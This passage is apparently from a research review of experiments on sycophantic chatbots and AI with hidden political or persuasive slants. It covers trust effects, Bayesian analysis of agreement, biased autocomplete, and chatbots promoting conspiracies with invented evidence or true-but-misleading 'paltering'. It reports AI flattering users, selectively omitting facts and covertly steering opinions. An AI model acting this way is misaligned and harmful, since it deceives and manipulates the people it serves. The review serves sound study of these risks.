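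Cheng and colleagues found that agreement also increases trust. Their three experiments, published in *Science* with 2,405 participants in total, concerned personal disputes instead of politics. In one, 800 people described a real conflict of their own to an AI instructed either to support or to criticize them. Across this experiment and the one with imagined disputes, participants rated the supportive AI 6% to 8% higher on performance trust (confidence in its capability) and 6% to 9% higher on moral trust. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

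Agreement also changed how these participants judged their own behavior. On a seven-point scale, people who had chatted live with the supportive AI rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who had chatted with the critical one. The supportive AI was less likely to mention the other person's perspective, an omission similar to the one-sided selection of facts in the political experiments. Such omissions may have influenced participants as much as what the chatbots said.

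Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether people called the AI objective. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that participants used terms such as "objective" and "fair" about equally often for the sycophantic AI and the AI that took the opposite side. Stanford University interprets this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

That claim goes beyond the result. A participant could notice that an AI agreed a great deal and still think its judgment was objective. The result also fits poorly with the idea that agreement makes an AI look less biased, because people should then have called the supportive version objective more often. Perhaps the measure was too coarse to show a difference. Cheng and colleagues counted how often people mentioned objectivity in their written impressions, whereas a direct question about bias would have prompted everyone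 to consider it.

The critical AI in the live chats was also biased, because its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants thus described an AI as objective about equally often whether it had instructions to side with them or against them. Another possible reading, then, is that AI systems seem objective partly because of how they write or what people expect of them, whichever side they take.

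In a separate experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. The more objective people thought it was, the more its agreement convinced them that they were in the right and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to see the adviser as objective, so the cause could run the other way, and people may have judged the adviser objective because they found its advice convincing.

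None of these experiments included a neutral AI for comparison. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read supposedly neutral responses as implicit support. Without a neutral baseline, it's hard to say whether the supportive AI gained trust or the critical one lost it.

Naveed and Fain help answer this question because they did include a default chatbot. Their participants discussed stronger content moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. Participants trusted it less than the default and rated it less respectful and less satisfying than all the other versions. Neither of the two sycophantic versions scored better than the default on trust, respectfulness or satisfaction.

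Naveed and Fain also tested the chatbots on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. Of the three versions for which they give figures, the objective one was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. Participants thus preferred a chatbot that was considerably easier to talk out of a correct answer than the objective one.

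These results suggest that people penalize disagreement more than they reward extra agreement. But the default version was hardly neutral. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the objective version, so ordinary chatbots may already agree so much that more agreement makes no difference to users. With only about 50 participants per version, the study could easily have missed a small advantage for the sycophantic versions.

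Although participants rated the four versions differently, they changed their opinions about equally often with each. Those who talked with the objective version were more likely than those who used the default to end up less confident. People may dislike an accurate chatbot partly because it makes them less sure of themselves.

### Less to argue against

Disagreement normally makes people think of objections. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966 to explain why. In his account, people value being free to make up their own minds, and pressure to adopt a view threatens that freedom. They defend it by becoming irritated and thinking of counterarguments, and some move further toward the opposite view.

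A chatbot that agrees with the user exerts no such pressure, and Sun and Wang's participants reported less reactance with the adaptive versions of their chatbot. This matters because looking for faults in an argument is one way people discover that it's bad. A user who already thinks driverless cars are dangerous has little reason to check the statistics in an answer that supports this view.

Reactance theory explains why people don't scrutinize agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement changes anybody's mind. A person can accept an argument without resistance and still believe what they did before. The claim that low resistance leads to stronger opinions depends on other evidence, such as the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

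People may also argue less simply because they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to persuade participants to abandon their initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

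Users seem to take an agreeing chatbot for an unbiased one because of what they believe about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought that it couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

At least some chatbots don't hold fixed positions. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues ran, the chatbots changed their positions more than the people did. Users who believe a chatbot's position is fixed could find its agreement especially convincing, because they won't suspect that it is responding to what they just said. They will probably assume it would have given anyone the same answer.

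This is an inference, however, because the chatbot in Tomaino's studies always argued against the participant. An experiment could test the inference by telling some users that a chatbot's position is fixed and others that its position depends on what users say, then having the chatbot agree with all of them.

Other research suggests that the AI label doesn't always matter. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognized it as an AI. People may be more willing to argue about a conspiracy they care about than about the best time to exercise, whoever they are talking to.

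Cheng and colleagues also varied the label, telling participants that the same response came either from an AI or from a person. The label did not significantly change the effect of agreement on their judgment of the dispute. This result is weaker evidence against Tomaino's explanation, though, because these participants read a single response and had no opportunity to argue back, so the label could not have discouraged them from arguing.

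### When praise arouses suspicion

In 1994, consumer behavior researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model, which can help explain when people see through a flatterer. They argued that people learn over their lives how salespeople, advertisers and others try to influence them, and that recognizing a tactic changes what it means to them. For example, a shopper who thinks a compliment is part of a sales pitch stops treating it as an opinion about the coat.

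This could explain why a complimentary tone made Sun and Wang's adaptive chatbot seem less authentic. Users can interpret praise alone as politeness, and agreement alone as a response to their own good arguments. When a chatbot both praises someone and adopts their opinion, the simplest explanation is that it's trying to please them. If so, a chatbot can agree with its users a great deal before they start to question its motives.

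Experiments since the 1990s have found that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers. A chatbot with social presence, meaning that it feels like a person, may gain trust, but users may also suspect it of having motives, as a person can. If it writes like a machine, it may seem to have nothing to gain from agreeing, so users may take its agreement for an unbiased conclusion.

However, people can trust a response less when they think an AI wrote it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the same response 1.09 points higher for moral trust, on a scale from 0 to 7, when it was labeled as written by a person rather than an AI. They also rated its quality higher. General faith in machines therefore can't explain any advantage of a machine-like tone. The tone may only affect whether people think the adviser is trying to please them.

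The evidence that warmth makes agreement less convincing is also weaker than it first appeared. In the journal version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, which corrects for the number of outcomes tested, a warm style no longer significantly reduced how much agreement increased users' willingness to use the AI again. It still significantly reduced the gain in moral trust, but the confidence interval came close to including zero.

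Experiments in which the chatbot opposes a view can show whether warmth makes people more suspicious in general. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city, Harborview, that was considering a flood-barrier system. Their 407 participants read an assessment in which experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm (with greetings, praise for the question and emojis) and whether it explained things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

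The most persuasive assistant was neutral and did not tailor its explanations. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive, as persuasion knowledge would predict if people saw either one as a tactic.

Warmth and tailoring together largely restored the assistant's persuasiveness, although they didn't make it more persuasive than the plain version. If suspicion built up with each added tactic, the assistant that used both should have been the least persuasive. One possible reason it wasn't is that an offer to explain something "based on your background" seems intrusive from a cold assistant but considerate from a friendly one. People may react to whether the parts of a chatbot's manner fit together rather than to how many tactics it uses.

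The versions of the assistant differed in how much they changed participants' confidence in the experts, but Yazan and colleagues detected no difference in how they affected participants' decisions. With every version, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI followed the assistant more often, even though they didn't trust it more.

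Trusting a chatbot less may not protect people from being persuaded by it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk with one of eight chatbots about donating to charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. The researchers suggest that pessimistic language can put people in a worse mood, which makes them more likely to comply.

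The difference in donations was only a tendency, and the chatbots' overall personalities had no significant effect on decisions. Participants who trusted their chatbot more were more likely to donate, but a style that lowers trust can apparently raise donations in another way. Neither Genç and colleagues nor Yazan and colleagues studied agreement, so their experiments cannot show at what point users begin to doubt a chatbot that supports their opinions.

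Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic chatbot is a more direct test because it had instructions to validate users as well as agree with them. Participants did not rate it significantly lower than the default chatbot, which is evidence against a low threshold. To find the threshold, researchers would need to vary the amount of praise in small steps and ask participants why they thought the chatbot agreed.

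### Agreement counted as evidence

An agreeable chatbot can mislead even users who don't want approval. When a knowledgeable source agrees with you, it's reasonable to become more confident if the source would have been less likely to agree had you been wrong. How much more confident you should become depends on how much less likely.

Suppose that a user is 60% sure of an opinion. They think that the chatbot agrees with them 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, then gives the following result after the chatbot agrees once:

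(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.48 ÷ 0.64 = 75%

The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. A 60% probability of being right means odds of 1.5 to 1. Because the user thinks agreement is twice as likely when they are right as when they are wrong, each agreement doubles the odds. Three agreements raise them to 3 to 1, then 6 to 1, then 12 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%.

But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is equally likely whether the user is right or wrong, so the odds should stay at 1.5 to 1 however many times it agrees. The table compares these odds with what the user believes, and with the odds for a chatbot that agrees 95% of the time when the user is right and 85% when they are wrong.

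| Number of agreements | What the user concludes | Justified if the chatbot agrees 95% or 85% of the time | Justified if it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 65% | 60% |
| 3 | 92% | 68% | 60% |

The user's only mistake in this example is misjudging how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. Their logic is sound, and they aren't biased toward their own opinion. The calculation also treats the three agreements as independent, which they usually wouldn't be. Asking the same chatbot again in the same conversation adds little new evidence.

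Disagreement from such a chatbot would be much more informative than agreement. It is three times as likely when the user is wrong as when the user is right, both under the user's assumptions (60% against 20%) and for the chatbot in the third column (15% against 5%). Either way, it should reduce the user's confidence from 60% to 33%. People who dismiss a disagreeing chatbot as biased are therefore ignoring what could be its most informative response.

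Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. If the community's verdicts were correct, a model with that average rate would be only about twice as likely to agree with someone who was right as with someone who was wrong, even if it supported every poster who was right. The user's assumption in the example is therefore close to the best case for those models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

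*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes a subtler version of the problem, in which the chatbot provides examples instead of just agreeing. The user starts with some data and several possible hypotheses, picks one with a probability that matches how strongly they believe it, and tells the chatbot. A helpful chatbot would respond with examples drawn from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one responds with examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user treats them as ordinary evidence.

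A user's belief in a hypothesis h after seeing the initial data d₀ is p(h | d₀). The chatbot draws its example d₁ from p(d | h*), where h* is the hypothesis that the user mentioned. To find the average belief after this exchange, Batista and Griffiths sum over all the hypotheses that users might have mentioned and all the examples that the chatbot might have given. The overall probability of each example equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, leaving p(h | d₀), the belief that users started with.

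Users learn nothing on average, but each becomes more certain. For example, if 100 people all consider explanation A 60% likely and explanation B 40% likely, about 60 of them will mention A to the chatbot and 40 will mention B. After enough supporting examples, the first group is almost sure of A and the second almost sure of B. The average belief in A is still about 60%, but everyone is now confident, and about 40 or 60 of them are wrong, depending on which explanation is true.

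The selection of examples in this process can mislead people even when every example is true, and a user who checked each one would find nothing wrong. This may be why one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, using a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone had the same rule, but the chatbot's instructions about which sequences to show differed between participants.

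| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot's default choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Came from a preset random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, although hardly any found the rule. Users who saw random even numbers found it five times as often and lost most of their misplaced confidence. A fifth version had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

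The results for confidence are clearer than those for discovery. Discovery did not differ significantly between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it. More people in the random group also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. Number puzzles have little in common with politics, where people start with stronger opinions and can get information elsewhere.

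The experiment also doesn't show what participants believed about the chatbot. It was supposed to help them find a rule in a game, so they had good reason to treat its sequences as fair evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration may already suspect that it tends to agree with people, and may discount its answers. To test this explanation directly, researchers would have to ask users how often they think a chatbot agrees with people who are wrong and compare their estimates with the true rate.

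People can roughly estimate that rate themselves. Batista and Griffiths suggest asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter. They expect it to affirm both. If it does, its agreement on this question is very weak evidence for either answer.

In longer conversations, the opinion itself can change. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another mathematical analysis, which found that even an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates their beliefs perfectly, can enter a "delusional spiral" with a sycophantic chatbot. For example, a user suggests they may have found a pattern in stock market data, and the chatbot supports the idea. The user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also supports. This user ends up with a claim they would probably have rejected at the beginning, whereas the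 user in the worked example above only became too sure of one opinion.

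## Laboratory evidence on chatbots with a hidden slant

Researchers have built chatbots and writing assistants with a hidden slant and tested them on several thousand people. Opinions usually moved modestly toward the slant, and many participants thought the AI was fair. Researchers almost always measured these opinions minutes after a short session.

### How an answer can lean and still sound impartial

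Suppose a city has tried free buses for a year and must decide whether to keep them. Bus trips rose by 30%, and buses spent less time at stops because nobody had to pay. The lowest-paid riders saved about $400 each. However, most of the new riders would otherwise have walked or cycled, and car traffic fell by 1%. Keeping the buses free would cost $12 million a year, or 2% of the city's budget. Two residents ask a chatbot whether the city should do it, and get these (invented) answers:

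> There are good arguments on both sides. Some people worry about how the city would pay for free buses. But bus trips rose by 30% during the trial, buses spent less time at stops, and the lowest-paid riders saved about $400 each. The cost would be 2% of the city's budget. How much is it worth to the city that everyone can get to work?

> There are good arguments on both sides. Bus trips rose during the trial, and some riders saved money. However, most of the new riders would otherwise have walked or cycled, and car traffic fell by just 1%. Free buses would cost taxpayers $12 million a year. Which services should the city cut to pay for them?

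Both answers are accurate and open by acknowledging two sides, but the first favors free buses and the second opposes them. They select different facts. The first omits that most new riders would otherwise have walked or cycled, and the second omits the faster stops. They also describe the same sum differently, as 2% of a budget in one and $12 million from taxpayers in the other.

Each answer also sounds fair because it includes a concession to the other side, but the concession is vague and the rebuttal that follows is specific. The order helps persuade, because the favored arguments come last and "however" marks them as more important. Each answer ends with a leading question. The first question presupposes that some people can't get to work without free buses, and the second that the money must come from cuts.

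In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested slanted chatbots on city budgets. The slanted chatbots differed most clearly in their framing. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. The mix of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, did not differ significantly between the slanted and neutral versions, although the difference was close to significant (p = .07). Because this comparison only describes what the chatbots did, it can't show that the framing is what changed people's minds.

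A chatbot can also mislead people without lying much. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories. It raised belief in them by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it was allowed to invent evidence. When told to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, though the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

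Part of that drop occurred because the restricted chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the original effect. The researchers call its use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering."

None of the experiments described here varied argument order or the use of concessions separately, so they don't show how much either technique contributes.

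### Biased suggestions while people write

People can also absorb a slant from software that finishes their sentences. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026). The design comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023), who found that an assistant slanted for or against social media changed both what people wrote and what they thought.

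In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, instructed to favor testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

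The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, covered the death penalty, genetically modified organisms, fracking and voting rights for felons. The suggestions leaned liberal on the first two topics and conservative on the others, according to a Cornell press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026). On the death penalty, someone might type "In my view" and see the assistant complete the sentence with a claim that executions violate the Constitution. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Unlike people who wrote alone, those who used the assistant moved toward its position.

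The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is about as much as Velez and colleagues measured after one openly persuasive conversation, although the topics were different.

Participants who read the list of arguments changed their views less than those who used the autocomplete. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the autocomplete works partly by getting people to put the views it suggests into their own writing. But Dolan reports that the people who saw suggestions and accepted none of them, about 30%, also changed their views.

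These findings are compatible if people borrowed the assistant's arguments in their own words. A simpler possibility is that the difference came from when and how often people saw the arguments. Participants could skim the list once before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they were thinking about the question. The result for people who accepted no suggestions is also less reliable than the main one, because they chose to decline them. But people who disliked the suggestions would probably end up further from the AI's position than other users, so the shift among those who declined is hard to dismiss.

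Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, or infer their opinion from it. The AI's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterward.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI shift from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's ideas. This supports a related explanation, that writers who start from the assistant's point may never recall their own objections. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the autocomplete study, told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help.

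### Chatbots with an undisclosed political leaning

Fisher and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on politically slanted conversations, using GPT-3.5. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the chatbot. The researchers set the leaning by adding text to each message, and participants knew only that they would be talking to an AI.

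In the first task, participants asked the chatbot about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end) or the Lacey Act (a 1900 US wildlife law). Most used it like a search engine, and 81% of opening messages just asked what the subject was.

Fisher and colleagues made eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot, one for each combination of party, slant and type of topic. In five, opinions moved significantly toward the slant. For example, the conservative chatbot reduced support for liberal-backed policies among both parties. The researchers attribute two of the other three results to ceiling effects, because Republicans already agreed with the conservative chatbot on conservative topics, and the neutral chatbot had already moved Democrats as far as the liberal one could on liberal topics. The same explanation covers the third result, for Republicans who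 discussed liberal topics with the liberal chatbot.

The second task asked participants to imagine that they were a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The largest changes occurred when the chatbot's slant was opposed to the participant's party:

| Change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
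|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Adding up the rows shows that each group moved about 8% of the total budget toward the other party's priorities. These changes are measured from people's own first drafts, and a neutral chatbot might have caused some changes too. Compared with the neutral version, only the two largest changes in each column were statistically significant.

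Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so many were taking advice they had requested. Because the city was imaginary, participants also had nothing at stake, which may have made them more willing to accept the advice.

A chatbot can persuade people without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views. One version had instructions to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, and another that it has gone too far, in each case only if the position was tenable. Neither version had instructions to change people's minds.

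Participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" version moved them 0.96 points toward its position, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points toward its own.

The chatbot also argued differently depending on its assigned side. An automated judge found that the "too far" version changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55% of conversations, compared with 21% to 27% for the other versions. This version engaged with the reasons people gave for their opinion in 92% of conversations with those who agreed with it, but only 24% with those who didn't. The "not far enough" version engaged with the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Frantzi and colleagues think the model argues more coherently for positions close to the ones it learned in training, but they acknowledge that there may just be fewer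 good arguments that feminism has gone too far.

### Slant that nobody asked for

Frantzi and colleagues also tested a chatbot with no assigned stance. It moved opinion 0.37 points toward "not far enough" (p = .011), almost exactly as far as the "too far" version moved people in the other direction. People who initially disagreed most with the "not far enough" position moved the most.

Fisher and colleagues also found that their neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal on liberal-backed topics. Yet the chatbot had refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political questionnaire, which suggests that refusing to state an opinion does not guarantee balance.

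A shift in opinion after talking to a default chatbot doesn't prove that its answers were slanted. Someone who has never heard of a policy may come to like it after an accurate explanation. Fisher and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no group that formed an opinion without a chatbot. Frantzi and colleagues had such a group, but it received no new information or arguments. To separate slant from learning, researchers could compare a default chatbot with an explanation that both supporters and opponents of the policy had approved as fair. The models in both studies are also old, and a newer one might lean in a different direction or not at all.

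The default chatbot in the feminism study was also the most sycophantic. The automated judge labeled a conversation sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it. It labeled 98% of conversations with the default version sycophantic, compared with about 87% for each of the other versions.

People enjoyed the sycophantic conversations more and felt the chatbot was closer to their views. They also found it more persuasive, but sycophancy had no detectable association with how much their opinions changed. This fits the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which validation made conversations more enjoyable and one-sided facts changed attitudes. The results also show how a chatbot can advance its own position and still seem to be on the user's side.

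The comparison is weak, however, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, judging from the percentages. The estimate is uncertain by roughly half a point in either direction, more than the entire effect of the default chatbot. The researchers also didn't control which conversations became sycophantic, so this part of the study can't establish cause and effect.

### Who noticed the slant

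In the autocomplete experiments, Science News reports, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The average shift shows that the assistant changed opinions, but some of the people who denied being influenced may have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a quarter of people moved two points and the rest didn't move. In the second case, three-quarters would be correct in denying any influence.

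Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would help, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. They warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. According to their abstract, neither reduced the shift. A general warning may be hard to act on, because knowing that an assistant is biased doesn't tell a writer which arguments it has left out. (Later tests of warnings and training come in the section on protections.)

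Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether their chatbot was biased. Of those who had used a slanted version, 54% said it likely or definitely was. The opinions and budgets of those who noticed the bias moved about as much as those of people who hadn't. The researchers take this as a sign that recognizing bias offers no protection.

Awareness of the slant may still help people resist it, despite this result. If everyone had guessed, about half would have said yes, so many of the 54% may not have detected anything. A comparison between lucky and unlucky guessers would show no difference even if real awareness helped a great deal. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot correcting economic misconceptions was less persuasive when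 people thought it was partisan, which is some evidence that suspicion can matter.

In the feminism study, the three versions of the chatbot changed participants' opinions by different amounts, but participants rated them about equally persuasive. How convincing people find a chatbot therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it has changed their minds.

### When people can see the advocacy

In some experiments, participants could easily recognize that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The chatbots that Costello and colleagues built argued as confident experts for or against a conspiracy theory, without pretending to weigh both sides. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. But the researchers concealed the chatbots' instructions, including permission to make up evidence. These chatbots resemble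 a dishonest advocate more than an adviser with a hidden slant, so their effects don't show how persuasive a subtler chatbot would be.

The four studies had 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75 out of 100. Participants then had a conversation, typically sending four or five messages, and rated the theory again.

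| Chatbot | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change in belief when it debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Promoting a theory worked about as well on average as debunking it, except with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-4o when it was instructed to be accurate. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The studies had no control group, but earlier research with the same method found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

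Participants' trust in AI also rose slightly more when the chatbot promoted the theory than when it debunked it. In the first study, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking (p = .028). A similar difference in the second study was not statistically significant. Participants also found the promoting chatbot's arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial, probably because they had chosen theories they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them. They rated the two chatbots about equally biased.

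One sentence in the paper, about the combined results of all four studies, reports higher ratings for the debunking chatbots. It contradicts the abstract, the discussion and the results of the individual studies, so its labels are probably reversed.

After the final ratings, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims the first had made. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points and ended up about 6 points lower than before the experiment. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, telling people about the bias afterward had no effect. The participants in the conspiracy study learned which claims were false and why, instead of just hearing that the AI was biased. A similar correction would be harder to write for a slanted answer made up of true statements, because it would have to supply whatever the answer left out.

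The effect on what people would say in public was also smaller. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, not quite a statistically significant change. People may be more careful about claims that could embarrass them than about what they privately believe.

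In a smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed 53 young adults in Hong Kong for two weeks. Participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Participants discussed other scenarios with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral questions.

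Among the 47 people who returned, ratings above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but only 26 people had given any. The researchers describe the effect as growing stronger over time, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those immediately after the conversation.

The design makes these results hard to interpret. When people rate something twice, unusually high and low ratings tend to move toward the middle, and the chatbot nearly always pushed in that direction. This tendency would be hard to see in the comparison scenarios because their average was already 5.4 and falls in the high ratings would offset rises in the low ones. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out, but randomizing the chatbot's direction for every rating would have been more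 convincing.

They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing. But people can like someone even when they realize that person is trying to change their mind. And judging a few short scenarios less harshly is not the same as changing one's core moral values.

### Paid participants, set topics and short chats

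Most of these participants came from paid online panels, and they had to engage with the AI to finish the study. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages in each task. Someone using a chatbot can normally skim an answer, change the subject or leave, so the experiments probably overstate how much attention a slanted answer would get at home.

The researchers also chose what most participants discussed. Fisher and colleagues deliberately picked obscure subjects on which few people had firm views. Costello and colleagues let people name their own conspiracy theory, but excluded anyone who was fairly sure it was true or false. Opinions are easier to move under these conditions than when people have strong commitments. Opinions also moved on the death penalty and feminism, which are tougher tests.

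The short sessions could bias the results in either direction. Participants usually gave their opinions while the arguments were still fresh, before they had talked to anyone else or seen the other side. But small shifts might accumulate if someone consulted the same slanted chatbot every day, so the eight-week field experiment on universal basic income usefully complements these studies.

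## Covert persuasion in everyday use

People who use a chatbot at home choose their own topics. To promote a policy for its operator without users noticing, the chatbot has to wait until the subject comes up and then keep its argument short. Velez and colleagues tested chatbots under these conditions and found that they had very little influence.

### Open persuasion in experiments

The British study mentioned earlier, which found an average shift of about 10 points, is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in 2025. They instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies. The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 2.3 points further than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information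 about the user added only 0.4 points on average.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary from one of the universities involved, the researchers doubted that the most persuasive conditions would be easy to reproduce. Few people may want a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot unless they are paid.

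In a study published in *Nature* the same year, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk during election campaigns to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon reports that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, and that relevant facts and evidence again accounted for most of the effect.

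In June 2026, researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Participants could also donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

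The AI seems to have had an advantage over the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. A chatbot that hides its aim in a passing remark loses most of this advantage.

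The effects also faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

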